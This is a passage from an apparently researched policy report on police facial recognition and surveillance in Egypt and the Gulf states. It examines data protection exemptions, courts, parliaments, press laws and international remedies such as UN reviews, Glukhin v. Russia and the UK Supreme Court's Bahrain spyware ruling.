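| Cameras and patrol cars, Kuwait | Interior Ministry | Patrol systems by national specialists; camera maker undisclosed | Records of citizens, residents and visitors | Finding wanted people | "Several" people a day |

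### Why foreign residents are easy to enrol and slow to complain

About 88 per cent of the UAE's residents are foreign. Foreign adults need a residence permit to live there legally, and must give the state a photograph and fingerprints to get one. Permits last only a few years, so the photographs stay recent. The immigration system therefore enrols foreign residents biometrically, and the people it misses are mostly those who entered or stayed illegally. In 2022 GDRFA Dubai, the emirate's residency directorate, announced that it would soon use face recognition in all its transactions, which would give it more chances to collect current photographs.

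The federal identity authority has built a car that uses these records. *UAE's smart inspection car can spot visa violators* (Dayanand, 2025) describes six cameras that capture faces within about ten metres, software that flags people whose residence status may have lapsed, and an officer who gets out to check their documents. The authority advertised that the car could verify 50 people a second, according to Gulf Today's *UAE displays smart car capable of verifying 50 individuals residency status* (2025).

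The car differs from an ordinary police camera because it has to identify everyone to find the few whose permits have expired. If it treats anyone it cannot recognise as lacking a permit, it will falsely accuse permit holders it fails to match, as would a Hajj checkpoint that did the same. The authority planned to deploy the first cars in early 2026, but in August 2026 it was still preparing pilot tests of an upgraded version, according to ICP's *Director General Reviews Upgraded Version of Smart Inspection Vehicle* (2026). There is therefore no evidence yet of how often the car errs. Inspectors recorded more than 32,000 visa violations without the car in the first half of 2025.

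Complaining is risky for migrant workers, because their permits usually depend on an employer and the authorities can cancel a permit or order deportation without a criminal trial. Someone wrongly stopped for an hour might win an apology by complaining, but would risk losing a job, a home and the income that a family abroad relies on. Most people would keep quiet. A low number of complaints in the Gulf is therefore weak evidence that mistakes are rare. This is more serious because some algorithms have higher false match rates on Asian faces.

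The UAE can also act against foreign residents without cameras. In *Protect Migrant Workers from Religious Profiling, Arbitrary Detention, and Deportation*, by the labour rights group Equidem, workers say police traced them through scans of their Emirates ID, the national identity card, at a Shia prayer hall, then detained and deported them. The workers say they went there only to pray, and according to Equidem the police did not dispute this. The account comes from a campaign group and the workers themselves. If it is accurate, police needed only a card reader at the door to identify the workers. With a face recognition camera, they would not need people to present a card.

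Fear grew during the 2026 attacks. Human Rights Watch interviewed 38 Indian, Nepali and Bangladeshi workers across all six states for *Gulf states repression of migrant workers during conflict* (2026) and concluded that arrests and warnings were leading workers to censor even their private messages. Of 35 people whom the UAE detained over posts in March, 19 were Indian. Thirty-eight interviews cannot show how common the fear is, but they show that people can censor themselves out of fear even when no software has flagged them.

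Citizens have more protection than foreign workers, but Kuwait and Bahrain stripped citizens of their nationality in reprisal during the crackdown on war posts, according to Amnesty International UK's *Gulf states arrest over 1,000 and strip citizenship for online war posts*. Citizens who can lose their nationality over a video have the same reason as foreign workers not to challenge the police.

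*The Gulf’s Smart City Future is Built on Total Surveillance*, an article by the human rights campaign group ECDHR, warns that predictive software may automatically flag migrant workers because of their profiles, but it cites no such case. The objection that residents cannot opt out of the cameras is better founded, since the cameras cover the roads and public transport that people need to get to work.

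### The governments' case and what residents think

Emirati officials say they want safety and have no interest in surveillance for its own sake. Omar Al Olama, the minister for artificial intelligence, said in 2019 that the country would use such cameras only if they helped it become "the safest city on earth".

The strongest single example comes from Abu Dhabi, where a woman stabbed someone to death in a shopping mall toilet. She had covered herself and hidden her car's number plates behind an Emirati flag. The police caught her within three days by following her movements on CCTV, according to CityLab (2016). But they solved the case before Falcon Eye's launch, and because she had covered herself, the officers' work in tracing her route helped more than any face match could have. The case therefore supports the use of cameras much more strongly than the use of face recognition.

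Evidence of deterrence is harder to find. The Gulf cities were known for low crime before these systems, and they also have strict punishments and residents who can lose their right to stay. A fall in crime after 2018 would not show whether the systems, the punishments or the risk of losing residency was responsible.

Many residents probably welcome the cameras, and feeling safe matters a great deal to people who walk home at night or leave children with a carer. According to the Dubai police's own figures, 99.9 per cent of people felt safe in the daytime in 2025 (Emirates 24|7, *Dubai Police report 99.9% daytime safety rating*, 2026). This measures feelings of safety, not approval of face recognition, and workers who fear deportation may hesitate to rate the police badly.

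Khaled Ahmad, a Palestinian computer engineer, told BuzzFeed News that security agents in Abu Dhabi had held him for five months and given him electric shocks before telling him he was innocent and deporting him. He said face recognition was good technology if the police used it against criminals, but he objected to its use by a government that arrests people for what they write online.

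## Domestic checks: data protection law, prosecutors, courts, parliaments and the press

Suppose a camera in Cairo mistakes a man for his wanted brother, as one in London did with Shaun Thompson. Officers stop him, realise the mistake an hour later and let him go. He wants to know why his face set off an alert and how to stop it happening again. Egypt and five of the six Gulf states have data protection laws that seem designed for such a request. He could also turn to a prosecutor, a court, a member of parliament, a journalist or the police's own inspectors.

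### What Egypt's data protection law leaves out

Egypt's Personal Data Protection Law, Law No. 151 of 2020, classes biometric data as sensitive. A company needs a licence to process it, and also needs the person's written consent unless another law allows the processing. Handling sensitive data unlawfully can bring at least three months in prison, a fine of 500,000 to five million Egyptian pounds, or both. People can ask whoever holds their data to show, correct or delete it, and the holder must reply within six working days. The law also provides for licensing camera systems in public spaces.

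None of this applies to the police. The law exempts personal data held by "national security authorities", which it defines as the presidency, the Defence and Interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority, an anti-corruption agency. The exemption depends only on who holds the data, so it covers the Interior Ministry's traffic files and the identity card photographs of nearly every adult as well as a list of terrorism suspects. The security authorities can apparently extend it too, because the same clause exempts data excluded "for other considerations" that they determine themselves.

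One further clause exempts data in police reports, investigations and court proceedings, and another exempts data processed "pursuant to a legal provision". A lawyer who got past the first exemption would probably still face one of these.

The man in Cairo could therefore write to the Interior Ministry, but the law would not require it to answer. He could complain to the regulator, the Personal Data Protection Center, but it has no power over data the ministry holds. Although British law also has a national security exemption, ordinary police work falls under a part of the Data Protection Act written for law enforcement. Edward Bridges won his case against South Wales Police in 2020 partly because the force had breached that part of the Act, an argument that is not available in Egypt.

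Under the law, if the security authorities ask, the Center must order a company to change, erase, withhold or stop circulating personal data by a deadline, and the company must obey. A shop could therefore have to delete its camera footage of a wrongful arrest.

The law could still apply to data used in policing when a body other than a security authority holds it. Mobile operators are not security authorities, so they need a licence for any face data they keep from the new checks on phone lines, but the law does not cover copies held by the Interior Ministry's civil registry. The developer responsible for the cameras in the new capital is state-owned, but the law does not list it as a security authority. It therefore arguably needs a licence if it holds the video, though no licence is needed if the Interior Ministry holds it. No one has said publicly which officials watch the video, so outsiders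 cannot tell whether the law applies.

### The regulator and its board

The Center belongs to the communications ministry. The prime minister appoints its executive director on the recommendation of the communications minister, who chairs its 11-member board. The Defence and Interior ministries, the General Intelligence Service and the Administrative Control Authority each have a seat. Decisions need a two-thirds majority of the members present, or eight votes at full attendance, so the four members from these security bodies can block any decision if they vote together.

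The telecoms regulator and the state's IT industry agency both helped to build the face checks for mobile lines. Each also has a seat on the board of the body that would receive complaints about those checks.

Complaints have to come from the person affected or someone else with a direct interest, which probably rules out campaign groups like those that brought the London case. The Center must decide within 30 working days, and the company concerned must comply within seven more. The Center may set fees of up to 20,000 pounds for exercising most rights under the law. Employees and board members who disclose case papers to anyone but investigators or courts risk a fine of 300,000 to three million pounds, so they could not lawfully show a reporter evidence of a fault. The board can publish confirmed violations, but only after the offender has ignored a warning.

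For five years the law was largely unenforceable. The communications minister had six months from its entry into force to issue detailed regulations, but they appeared only on 1 November 2025, as Decree 816. The decree came into force the next day and gave organisations until 1 November 2026 to comply. The police remain exempt, because a ministerial decree cannot remove an exemption that parliament wrote into the law.

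The Center is now working, at least as a licensing office. In *As the Compliance Deadline Nears* (2026), Masaar, an Egyptian group that works on technology and law, describes the Center's guidance for licence applicants and finds that the guidance contradicts the law. The law gives the Center 90 days from a complete application, the decree gives it 90 working days, and the guidance counts from the day the application arrives. Ninety working days is about 18 weeks, so a company that wanted to be sure of an answer before the deadline had to file a complete application by late June. If the Center does not reply, the application counts as rejected. Masaar wants the Center to give explicit decisions with reasons, which applicants could then challenge in court.

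It is unclear whether the Center has penalised anyone yet. If it has not, that means little so far, because the grace period ended only five weeks ago and the Center must warn offenders before it suspends a licence.

### How the Gulf laws treat the police

| State | Law | Position of the police | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egypt | Law 151 of 2020 | Data held by the Interior Ministry and four other bodies is exempt | A centre under the communications minister |
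| UAE | Federal Decree-Law 45 of 2021 | Government data, government bodies and data held by security and judicial authorities are exempt | UAE Data Office |
| Saudi Arabia | Personal Data Protection Law of 2021, amended in 2023 | Public bodies are covered, but need no consent for security purposes | SDAIA, the state AI authority |
| Bahrain | Law 30 of 2018 | Security-related processing by the Interior and Defence ministries and other security bodies is exempt | The justice ministry, acting as the data protection authority |
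| Qatar | Law 13 of 2016 | State bodies may set aside consent and some other duties for national security or criminal investigation | An office in the National Cyber Security Agency |
| Oman | Royal Decree 6 of 2022 | State bodies exercising their powers are exempt, as is processing for national security | The transport and communications ministry |

Kuwait has no general data protection law. Its telecoms regulator has privacy rules, but these are for communications companies and similar services.

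The UAE's exemption is the widest, since it would cover a municipal parking office as well as the police. Saudi Arabia and Qatar tie theirs to the purpose of the processing, so a complainant could in principle argue that a particular use falls outside the exemption. For example, Saudi officials who used pilgrims' faces for advertising could not easily claim a security purpose.

In Saudi Arabia, though, the complaint would go to SDAIA, which would be judging its own work at the Hajj. Qatar's regulator is a cyber security agency, which is separate from the police but still part of the government. None of the six regulators in the table is independent of ministers in the way that Britain's ICO is.

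### Who authorises surveillance

Egypt's constitution allows the state to monitor communications only with a reasoned court order, for a limited time. Under the new Criminal Procedure Code, in force since October 2026, prosecutors in ordinary cases must still ask a judge, who can allow monitoring for up to 30 days and renew it. The 2015 anti-terrorism law, however, lets prosecutors approve monitoring themselves for renewable 30-day periods. They can also approve filming in private places.

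These rules cover phone calls, messages and private rooms, and none was written for searching for faces in a public street. An officer might therefore need a judge's approval to listen to a suspect's phone for a month but no approval to search for the same person's face on every connected camera for a year. The police would say that anyone may look at people in the street, which was a good argument when it took one officer to follow one person but is much weaker when software can search weeks of video from a whole city.

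Egypt's 2018 cybercrime law requires service providers to keep users' data for 180 days and give the security authorities technical help on request. Once a face match has produced a name and the new registration checks have tied that name to a phone line, officers can ask for 180 days of records.

### Whether a defendant can contest a face match

To challenge a match, a defence lawyer would need at least the two images, the similarity score, the threshold, the number of faces the software searched and the other people it suggested. Without the last two, the lawyer cannot tell a strong match from the top entry in a list of weak ones.

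Egyptian law offers no obvious way to get them. The right to see one's own data does not extend to the Interior Ministry's files, so the lawyer would have to persuade the judge to order disclosure or appoint an expert. Judges can do either, but they are also free to convict on the remaining evidence.

The data protection law may help the prosecution. Article 11 gives digital evidence derived from personal data the same weight as written evidence if it meets technical standards in the regulations. A face match is derived from personal data, but the rest of the law does not cover the data behind a police match, so it is uncertain whether a court would give the match this weight or hold it to those standards.

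The more likely problem is that the case file would not mention the match. Officers of Egypt's National Security Agency, which handles political cases for the Interior Ministry, often attribute their findings to secret sources and refuse to name them in court. If they treated the software as another secret source, the defence would have no match to contest. The same can happen in the UAE, where the Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice found that no public rule requires prosecutors to disclose that they used AI.

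Remote hearings add another difficulty. Egypt's justice ministry has announced training for judges and lawyers in electronic attendance, online filing and AI transcription. According to Masaar's *‘Wasl’ Newsletter* (2026), the training mostly covers how to operate the system. It is largely unclear how lawyers can consult a client in private or record an objection when the connection fails while the court is looking at evidence. Two face images would be hard to compare over a poor video link. Masaar recommends letting courts suspend or repeat any step that a technical failure has spoiled, and letting the parties correct automatic transcripts before a judge approves them.

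An algorithm's match hardly matters where courts accept disputed confessions. Police in Bahrain arrested Sheikh Baqir Hasan Ali Ali, a 60-year-old preacher, at his home in May 2026. *Profile in Persecution* (2026), by ADHRB, a campaign group that works on Bahrain, alleges that they had no warrant, that he was tortured into confessing and that his trial was unfair. This is one side's account and does not concern cameras. But if it is right, a prosecutor in such a case could rely on the confession and would not need to defend an algorithm in court.

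### How courts review detention

A false match does far less damage if a judge sees the suspect within a day or two. In the UAE, prosecutors can hold a suspect for up to about three weeks under ordinary criminal procedure, or up to six months under the counter-terrorism law, before a judge has to approve more time. Several recent cases suggest that authorities may not observe even these limits.

In November 2026 Human Rights Watch reported that the authorities had arbitrarily detained at least five Shia Muslim foreign residents since the US and Israeli strikes on Iran began in February. Cameras are not known to have played any part, but a foreign resident stopped because of a face match would enter the same system.

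Human Rights Watch had documented a similar pattern in a 2021 report. It interviewed relatives of ten Pakistani Shia men whom the UAE had arrested between September and November 2020, and one of the men after his release. It considered at least four of them forcibly disappeared, meaning that officials held them and refused to say where, and courts cannot review a detention that the state does not admit to. All the families knew of other Pakistani Shia men whom state security had taken.

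Samuel Peter Oyay, a South Sudanese political commentator, was still in a UAE prison without charge in September 2026, a year after his arrest, according to Human Rights Watch. Either no judge had reviewed his detention, or judges had kept renewing it with no charge to test. Either situation would make it hard for a detainee to show a court that a computer had made a mistake.

The UAE can keep prisoners in custody after their sentences end. Its counter-terrorism law lets prosecutors ask a court to send prisoners they still consider dangerous to "counselling" centres for no fixed period. Ali Abdullah Fath Ali al-Khaja, a political prisoner, died in al-Razeen prison in November 2025 after more than 13 years in custody. Human Rights Watch says the authorities had held him beyond the end of his original sentence.

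Egypt's new code shortens the longest permitted pretrial detention from two years to 18 months for the gravest crimes and from 18 months to a year for other felonies. The value of this improvement depends on whether prosecutors give up a practice that Egyptian lawyers call rotation. Prosecutors add a detainee who is due for release to a new case with much the same charges, and the detention period is counted from zero again.

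### Whether a court could stop a system

Egypt has judicial review through the administrative courts of the State Council, which can annul ministries' decisions and have sometimes ruled against the Interior Ministry. In October 2010, under President Mubarak, the highest of these courts upheld a ruling that the ministry's police guards had to leave Cairo University.

In the closest Egyptian precedent on security and technology, the outcome depended heavily on political timing. During the uprising of January 2011, the government cut off phone and internet services. In May, three months after Mubarak fell, an administrative court fined him, his prime minister and his interior minister a total of 540 million pounds for the damage to the economy. The highest administrative court overturned the fines in 2018. A year later, constitutional amendments let the president choose the heads of the judicial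 bodies, including the State Council.

A lawsuit against the ministry's operations centre is possible in theory, but the claimant would have to show that a decision exists and affects them. Bridges managed this because the police in Cardiff had announced their cameras and put them on marked vans, while an Egyptian claimant could point only to a promotional film.

The 1981 law that set up Kuwait's administrative courts explicitly bars them from hearing cases about nationality, the deportation of foreigners, newspaper licences and places of worship. A foreign worker deported after a false match could not ask these courts to annul the deportation. The bar on nationality cases has become important for citizens too. Stockwood (2026), in *Kuwaiti authorities are stripping activists and dissidents of their nationality*, published by the Gulf Centre for Human Rights, blames changes to the nationality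 law, the suspension of parliament and the revision of the constitution for a wave of revocations among critics of the government. A Kuwaiti who loses citizenship becomes a foreigner, whom the government can deport without review by these courts.

### Amira al-Adly's questions

The clearest attempt by a legislator in any of these states to question a face database came in Egypt in August 2026, over the face checks for mobile lines. Amira al-Adly, a member of a cross-party group of young politicians, raised the issue on 16 August in a phone interview with a television programme. Egypt Independent reports that she asked whether the checks were meant only to stop people registering lines in other people's names or were also a step towards a national digital identity, how the state would protect the data, and who would oversee it.

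Al-Adly thought face checks were the wrong remedy. In her view, shop employees caused the false registrations by misusing customers' identity cards to meet sales targets, so the answer was to deal with the employees. Al-Shorouk (2026), an Egyptian newspaper, quoted her in a headline as blaming administrative failings. Masaar made the related point in a podcast that a face check can confirm who someone is, but not that they agreed to a contract. Its alternatives include messaging customers whenever somebody registers a line in their name, and giving them an easy way to dispute it. Neither would require new biometric data.

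But she called biometric data a matter of national security and wanted a "sovereign entity" to supervise it. In Egypt that phrase usually refers to the presidency, the army or the intelligence and security services, which the data protection law exempts. Her proposal could have made the data safer from criminals and phone shop staff while removing it from the only regulator with any authority over it.

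Some of her questions received a partial answer. By the next morning, the chair of the House communications committee had said that the checks would start on 1 September and that companies would not get the data, according to Al-Shorouk. His statement did not specify which part of the state would, and it is unclear whether he was replying to her. The launch announcement later that month tied the system to a national digital identity, so the checks were for both of the purposes she had raised in her first question.

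The committee that should scrutinise the telecoms regulator was promoting the regulator's project. On 8 August the committee's chair, Ahmed Badawi, announced an agreement with the regulator to activate phone lines using facial verification within a month, Al-Shorouk reported. The regulator decided to speed up the checks three days later, on 11 August, according to *NTRA Tightens SIM Registration Verification with Biometric Checks via Mobile Apps* (Nawar, 2026).

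Egypt's constitution gives members of parliament stronger tools than a television interview. They can submit written questions, which ministers must answer, or file an interpellation, a formal challenge that leads to a debate and can end in a vote of no confidence. The House is normally in recess in August, which may be why al-Adly used the press. A formal question in the autumn session would show whether ministers will say on the record which agency holds the selfies.

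Outside parliament, 19 Egyptian and international rights groups also objected to compulsory biometrics for phone users, according to Egypt Window (2026), an opposition website. The trial still began on 25 August. Neither the groups nor al-Adly appears to have changed the system or its timetable.

Parliaments in the Gulf are a weaker check. Kuwait's assembly, once the strongest, has been suspended since 2024. Bahrain's elected chamber can question ministers, but the main opposition groups are barred from standing. Qatar's constitution lets its Shura Council remove a minister by a two-thirds vote, but Qatar ended elections to the council in 2024. The councils in Saudi Arabia and the UAE are only advisory.

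### Laws that punish reporting on the police

In June 2014 the Egyptian newspaper El Watan published details of an Interior Ministry tender for software to monitor social media, so the public learned about the system before the police had it. Rights lawyers went to court over the plan. Publication did not stop the purchase, and that September BuzzFeed News reported that the monitoring had begun.

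Such a report would be riskier to publish now. Under the 2015 anti-terrorism law, publishing an account of a terrorist attack or counter-terrorism operation that contradicts the Defence Ministry's official version is punishable by a fine of 200,000 to 500,000 pounds. Under the penal code, spreading false news that disturbs public order carries up to a year in prison. A reporter who wrote that face recognition had led the police to the wrong man in a terrorism case could be prosecuted under both laws, and would need documents from the ministry to prove the story.

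The authorities can also act against the outlet. Running a news website without a licence from the media regulator can bring a fine of one to three million pounds, closure and the confiscation of equipment. Masaar argued in a 2025 paper that the offence is vague, because the law does not make clear what counts as establishing or operating a site or who is criminally responsible, and that the penalties may be disproportionate. A small outlet that cannot get a licence could lose its business over one story about the police.

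The UAE's 2021 law on rumours and cybercrime sets a minimum of one year in prison and a fine of 100,000 dirhams for spreading false news that contradicts official statements, and doubles both in a crisis. It also punishes online material that mocks the state or its institutions or damages their reputation. Saudi Arabia's cybercrime law allows up to five years in prison for material that harms public order or religious values. Neither law mentions police technology, but an article about wrongful stops linked to Oyoon could fall under the wording of either. All six Gulf governments further tightened restrictions on speech and assembly during the 2026 conflict, according to Human Rights Watch.

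These laws help explain why much of what outsiders know about these systems comes from trade fairs, foreign reporters and exiles. They also make it hard to measure how well the press works as a check, because nobody can count the stories that editors dropped.

Press reporting can still prompt official action when the police are not the target. Newspapers covered the scandal over falsely registered phone lines, and the regulator acted within weeks. But private companies were at fault in that case, and the state's remedy gave the state more data about its citizens.

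### AI charters, ethics rules and inspectorates

The other checks all come from outside the police, but governments in the region prefer to point to their own rules. In 2024 the UAE published a charter for developing and using AI, with 12 principles that include human oversight, privacy and avoiding bias. Saudi Arabia's SDAIA has AI ethics principles under seven headings and a voluntary scheme that awards badges to organisations that follow them. Egypt issued a charter for responsible AI in 2023.

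The principles are sensible. If Dubai's police applied the UAE charter's clause on bias to the software that scores drivers, they would have to explain why nationality is an input. But the charter creates no offence, no right to complain and no body that could order the police to remove that input.

The interior ministries also have inspectors. Egypt's ministry investigates its own officers, and Dubai's police have had a human rights department since the 1990s. Bahrain went furthest. After an inquiry into its crackdown on the 2011 protests, it created an ombudsman for complaints about Interior Ministry staff, although the office is attached to that ministry. These bodies are designed to handle misconduct by individual officers, such as hitting someone or taking a bribe. An inspector could punish an officer for ignoring an obvious mismatch between two faces, but would have to understand thresholds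 and watchlists to find out why the facial recognition system had matched them.

No charter, ethics review or inspectorate in Egypt or the Gulf is known to have made the police withdraw a system, raise a threshold or delete a watchlist. This may have happened in private, since ministries rarely disclose their mistakes. An ethical objection could in theory have delayed the UAE's visa inspection car, which missed its planned launch in early 2026, but engineering trouble is a more likely cause.

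Internal checks can work. The Metropolitan Police began reviewing their old policy before Thompson and Carlo sued, but by then officers knew that campaigners were watching the cameras and that courts had ruled against another force. An inspector in Cairo or Riyadh who recommends switching off a system can't cite such pressure and has to persuade the minister who bought it.

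## Scrutiny from abroad: UN bodies, foreign courts and investigators

The man in Cairo whom a camera mistook for his brother could also seek help abroad. UN experts and foreign judges do not depend on an Egyptian minister for their jobs, and a researcher in Toronto can publish things that a reporter in Cairo cannot. But outsiders have no right to enter a command centre, and few can give orders to a foreign police force.

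### Which treaties bind which state

The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with privacy. Egypt ratified it in 1982, according to the UN human rights office (OHCHR) in *Tables for UN Compilation on Egypt* (2019). Kuwait joined in 1996 and Bahrain in 2006, according to Gulf Labour Markets and Migration's *International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights (ICCPR)*. Qatar joined in 2018. Oman joined in 2025, according to OHCHR's *Tables for UN Compilation on Oman* (2026). Saudi Arabia and the UAE have never signed or joined.

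Members must report to the Human Rights Committee, a group of 18 independent experts, and answer its questions. People can bring their own cases to the committee only if their state has also accepted a separate protocol, and none of the seven has. Britain has not accepted it either, but people there can go to the European Court of Human Rights.

Saudi Arabia accepts individual complaints under the UN disability convention, as OHCHR's *Tables for UN Compilation on Saudi Arabia* (2018) shows. In theory, a blind pilgrim turned away at a face-recognition checkpoint could therefore complain to a UN committee, but a sighted pilgrim could not.

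The African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights binds Egypt, whose government reported on the years 2019 to 2024 in its *Combined Eighteenth and Nineteenth Periodic Reports of the Arab Republic of Egypt* (2025). Egyptians who have first tried the courts at home can complain to the African Commission, which ruled against Egypt in a decision published in 2013 over assaults on four women at a Cairo demonstration in 2005. But the commission can only make recommendations, and the charter has no article on privacy. The Arab Charter on Human Rights, which Saudi Arabia and the UAE have joined, does protect privacy, but its committee examines only governments' reports.

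The UN's Working Group on Arbitrary Detention can take up a case against any state, regardless of which treaties that state has joined. It has issued several opinions on detentions under Egypt's anti-terrorism laws, according to OHCHR's *Compilation of information* (2024). Its opinions are not binding, and it would have little to say about someone released after an hour. Contacting the UN can also be dangerous. The same compilation cites the Secretary-General's reporting on people whom the authorities allegedly targeted or held for long periods because they had cooperated with the UN.

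### What the UN reviews said, and how governments answered

The UN Human Rights Committee last examined Egypt in early 2023. Omar Marwan, then justice minister, told its members that the exercise of freedoms required control, according to UN Geneva (2023). In its *Concluding observations on the 5th periodic report of Egypt* (2023), published that April, the committee strongly criticised what can happen to people after the police find them. It was concerned that security agencies interfered in decisions to release detainees, even after courts had acquitted them. It also had reports that officials denied lawyers documents they needed for a defence, and that the media regulator had blocked hundreds of websites.

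The UN Human Rights Committee asked Egypt to stop rotating detainees from one case to another. The UN Committee against Torture also wanted shorter limits on pretrial detention. Egypt's new Criminal Procedure Code does shorten them, so the UN experts may have had some influence, although Egyptian lawyers and rights groups had pressed for the same change.

Surveillance got much less attention. The compilation that the UN human rights office prepared for Egypt's review in January 2025 has no heading for privacy between fundamental freedoms and marriage and family life. Rights groups had earlier objected, in a statement carried by IFEX, a network of free expression groups, that a UN review of Egypt had left privacy out. They also said that in practice nobody enforced the telecommunications law's requirement of a warrant for some surveillance.

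That review was a Universal Periodic Review, in which other governments question a state every few years and recommend changes. It is the only regular UN review of a country's whole human rights record that also covers Saudi Arabia and the UAE. The Committee for Justice (2025), a rights group, counted 265 recommendations that Egypt accepted, 16 that it partly accepted and 62 that it "noted", and called Egypt's approach selective and evasive. In a written reply published by the UN Human Rights Council (2025), Egypt said it had noted recommendations that faced legal obstacles, conflicted with national values or contained inaccurate information.

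The number of UN recommendations Egypt accepted means little. OHCHR's *UPR of Egypt (4th Cycle)* (2025) lists the recommendations with Egypt's answers. Egypt agreed to ratify the UN convention on migrant workers, which it had already ratified in 1993, and accepted Togo's advice to speed up the new Criminal Procedure Code, a bill that rights groups opposed. Many other acceptances commit Egypt only to "consider" or "continue" something. When the Human Rights Council adopted the outcome in July 2025, the Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights, a Cairo group, said in *Egypt UN Rights Review Concluded* (2025) that the government had painted a parallel reality.

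Saudi Arabia's record raises similar doubts. At its review in January 2024, the head of its delegation put the implementation rate for past recommendations at 80 per cent, according to the Geneva Centre for Human Rights Advancement and Global Dialogue's *Universal Periodic Review of the Kingdom of Saudi Arabia* (2024). Yet OHCHR's *Compilation of information* for the same review notes that Saudi Arabia had not ratified any of its four outstanding core treaties since the previous review. Oman did join the covenant between its last two reviews. Reviewers routinely urge states to join treaties, so the process may have contributed.

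The UN is also short of money. Its cash crisis prevented the Human Rights Committee from holding its autumn 2025 session, as the committee's rapporteur explained in UN Geneva's *Human Rights Committee Concludes One Hundred and Forty-Fifth Session* (2026).

### A lone protester on the Moscow metro

The leading international judgment on face recognition and protest is the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Glukhin v. Russia* (2023). On 23 August 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of Konstantin Kotov, an activist facing up to five years in prison over peaceful protests. Pictures appeared on a public Telegram channel, and a police anti-extremism unit found them the next day. The pictures did not include his name, but by 26 August officers knew who he was and where he lived, and on 30 August they arrested him at a metro station. He said the officers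 told him face recognition cameras had identified him.

A Moscow court fined him 20,000 roubles, about 283 euros. Russian law requires a lone protester to notify the authorities before using a "quickly (de)assembled object", and the court decided that the cardboard figure counted as one.

Glukhin could not prove that the police had used facial recognition to identify him. Their report mentioned only "operational-search activities", and Russian law did not require them to log a face search or tell him about it. The judges in Strasbourg inferred that the police had run one, because officers had identified a stranger from a picture within two days and given no other explanation. The Russian government did not answer the judges' direct question about the software, but in its defence it cited a decree requiring metro cameras that can identify "target persons".

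The judges also relied on research by OVD-Info, a Russian human rights media project. It had counted 219 cases in 2018 in which police detained people after a protest was over, and found that the practice became widespread in 2020. In their files on such cases, police typically wrote that an officer had "identified" someone, without explaining how. A defence lawyer in Cairo could make the same argument from the speed of an arrest, but would need judges willing to treat the Interior Ministry's silence as evidence against it.

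In Glukhin v. Russia, the European Court of Human Rights strongly doubted that Russia's rules were good enough. They allowed the police to process biometric data in connection with any judicial proceedings and did not limit whom the police could target, and the government pointed to no authorisation procedure or supervision. But the court decided the case on whether the measures were necessary. It considered face recognition particularly intrusive and held that live face recognition required the highest level of justification. Glukhin had endangered nobody and obstructed nothing, and the data revealed his political opinions. The court found violations of his rights to private life and free expression and awarded him 9,800 euros, plus 6,400 euros in costs.

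Edward Bridges lost on proportionality in the South Wales case because the system deleted his data almost at once. The Moscow police kept images of Glukhin, identified him and arrested him. The two results are therefore compatible. Cocito (2024) stresses in *Glukhin v. Russia* that the judges did not find police face recognition in itself incompatible with fundamental rights, and expressly limited their ruling to Glukhin's case.

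Before Glukhin won his case, Russia had left the system that could have enforced the ruling. The Council of Europe, the 46-member organisation behind the court, expelled it in March 2022 after the invasion of Ukraine, and the European Convention ceased to bind it that September. Moscow had more than 220,000 cameras with live face recognition in 2022. The court could still rule because the events were earlier, but the Russian government had stopped replying, and in June 2022 Russia had passed a law against carrying out the court's later judgments. The judgment is therefore likely to have its main effect on judges in the states that stayed, which do not include Egypt and the Gulf monarchies because they were never members.

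### What the UN could prove about Iran without going there

In November 2022 the UN Human Rights Council set up a fact-finding mission on Iran after the death in custody of Jina Mahsa Amini, a 22-year-old woman police had arrested over her headscarf. Iran did not let the investigators in. They worked from interviews with victims and witnesses, documents, images and official statements, and asked whether this evidence gave reasonable grounds to believe that an alleged event had happened, a lower standard than a criminal court would use.

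In March 2025 the UN fact-finding mission on Iran described a phone app called Nazer, which lets police and vetted members of the public report a car carrying a woman without a headscarf. The user enters the number plate, place and time. The police receive an alert, and the car's registered owner receives a text message warning that officers may impound the car. In September 2024 the authorities extended the app to women in ambulances, taxis and public transport. The mission also reported drones watching for uncovered women in Tehran and southern Iran, and face recognition software at the gate of Amirkabir University in Tehran to check female students.

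The evidence for the app is strong because drivers receive its warnings on their phones and can show them to investigators abroad. The warnings do not show that police used facial recognition, however, since a number plate is enough to find a car's owner. Iranian police had announced in 2023 that they would use street cameras to identify women without headscarves, but the announcement does not show how many women were identified or misidentified. The investigators would have needed the police's own logs to find out.

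Iran rejected the findings of the Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission. The mission also preserves evidence for possible prosecutions, so its work may matter more later than it does now. The Council has never set up a comparable mission for Egypt.

### Suing Bahrain and Saudi Arabia in London

Some exiles have taken Gulf governments to court in Britain over spyware. Saeed Shehabi, a Bahraini opposition figure, and Moosa Mohammed, an activist and photographer, both live in Britain. They allege that from about September 2011 Bahrain's agents infected their computers with FinSpy, a program that can read files and switch on the camera and microphone. They learned of it in 2014 through material published by WikiLeaks, the research group Bahrain Watch or both, and say the discovery caused them psychiatric harm. They sued in 2020. The Jerusalem Post reports that Bahrain denies the hacking.

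Bahrain argued that a British court could not hear the case. Under the State Immunity Act 1978, nobody can sue a foreign state in Britain unless an exception applies. One exception covers death, personal injury and damage to property "caused by an act or omission in the United Kingdom". Bahrain's agents were probably abroad and the server was in Bahrain, so the dispute depended on where the hacking took place.

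On 27 July 2026, the UK Supreme Court ruled against Bahrain by three votes to two in *The Kingdom of Bahrain (Appellant) v Shehabi and another (Respondents)*. The majority held that someone who hacks a computer in Britain from abroad acts in Britain. A European treaty on state immunity requires the person responsible to be in the country, but Parliament left that condition out of the State Immunity Act, and the majority took the omission to be deliberate. They compared hacking to an explosion caused by a drone steered from abroad, which would infringe British sovereignty as much as an explosion set off by an agent in the country.

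Lord Leggatt, dissenting, thought that a person acts where they are, so an agent who types commands in Bahrain acts in Bahrain, even if a camera then switches on in London. He found no instance of another state applying such a wide exception and concluded that the ruling put Britain in breach of international law. His reading fits the ordinary idea of an act at least as well as the majority's, but it would let a state avoid a lawsuit by keeping its agents at home.

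The Supreme Court ruled on assumed facts. The case has gone back to the High Court, where the two men still have to prove that Bahrain was behind the spyware and that it caused their injuries.

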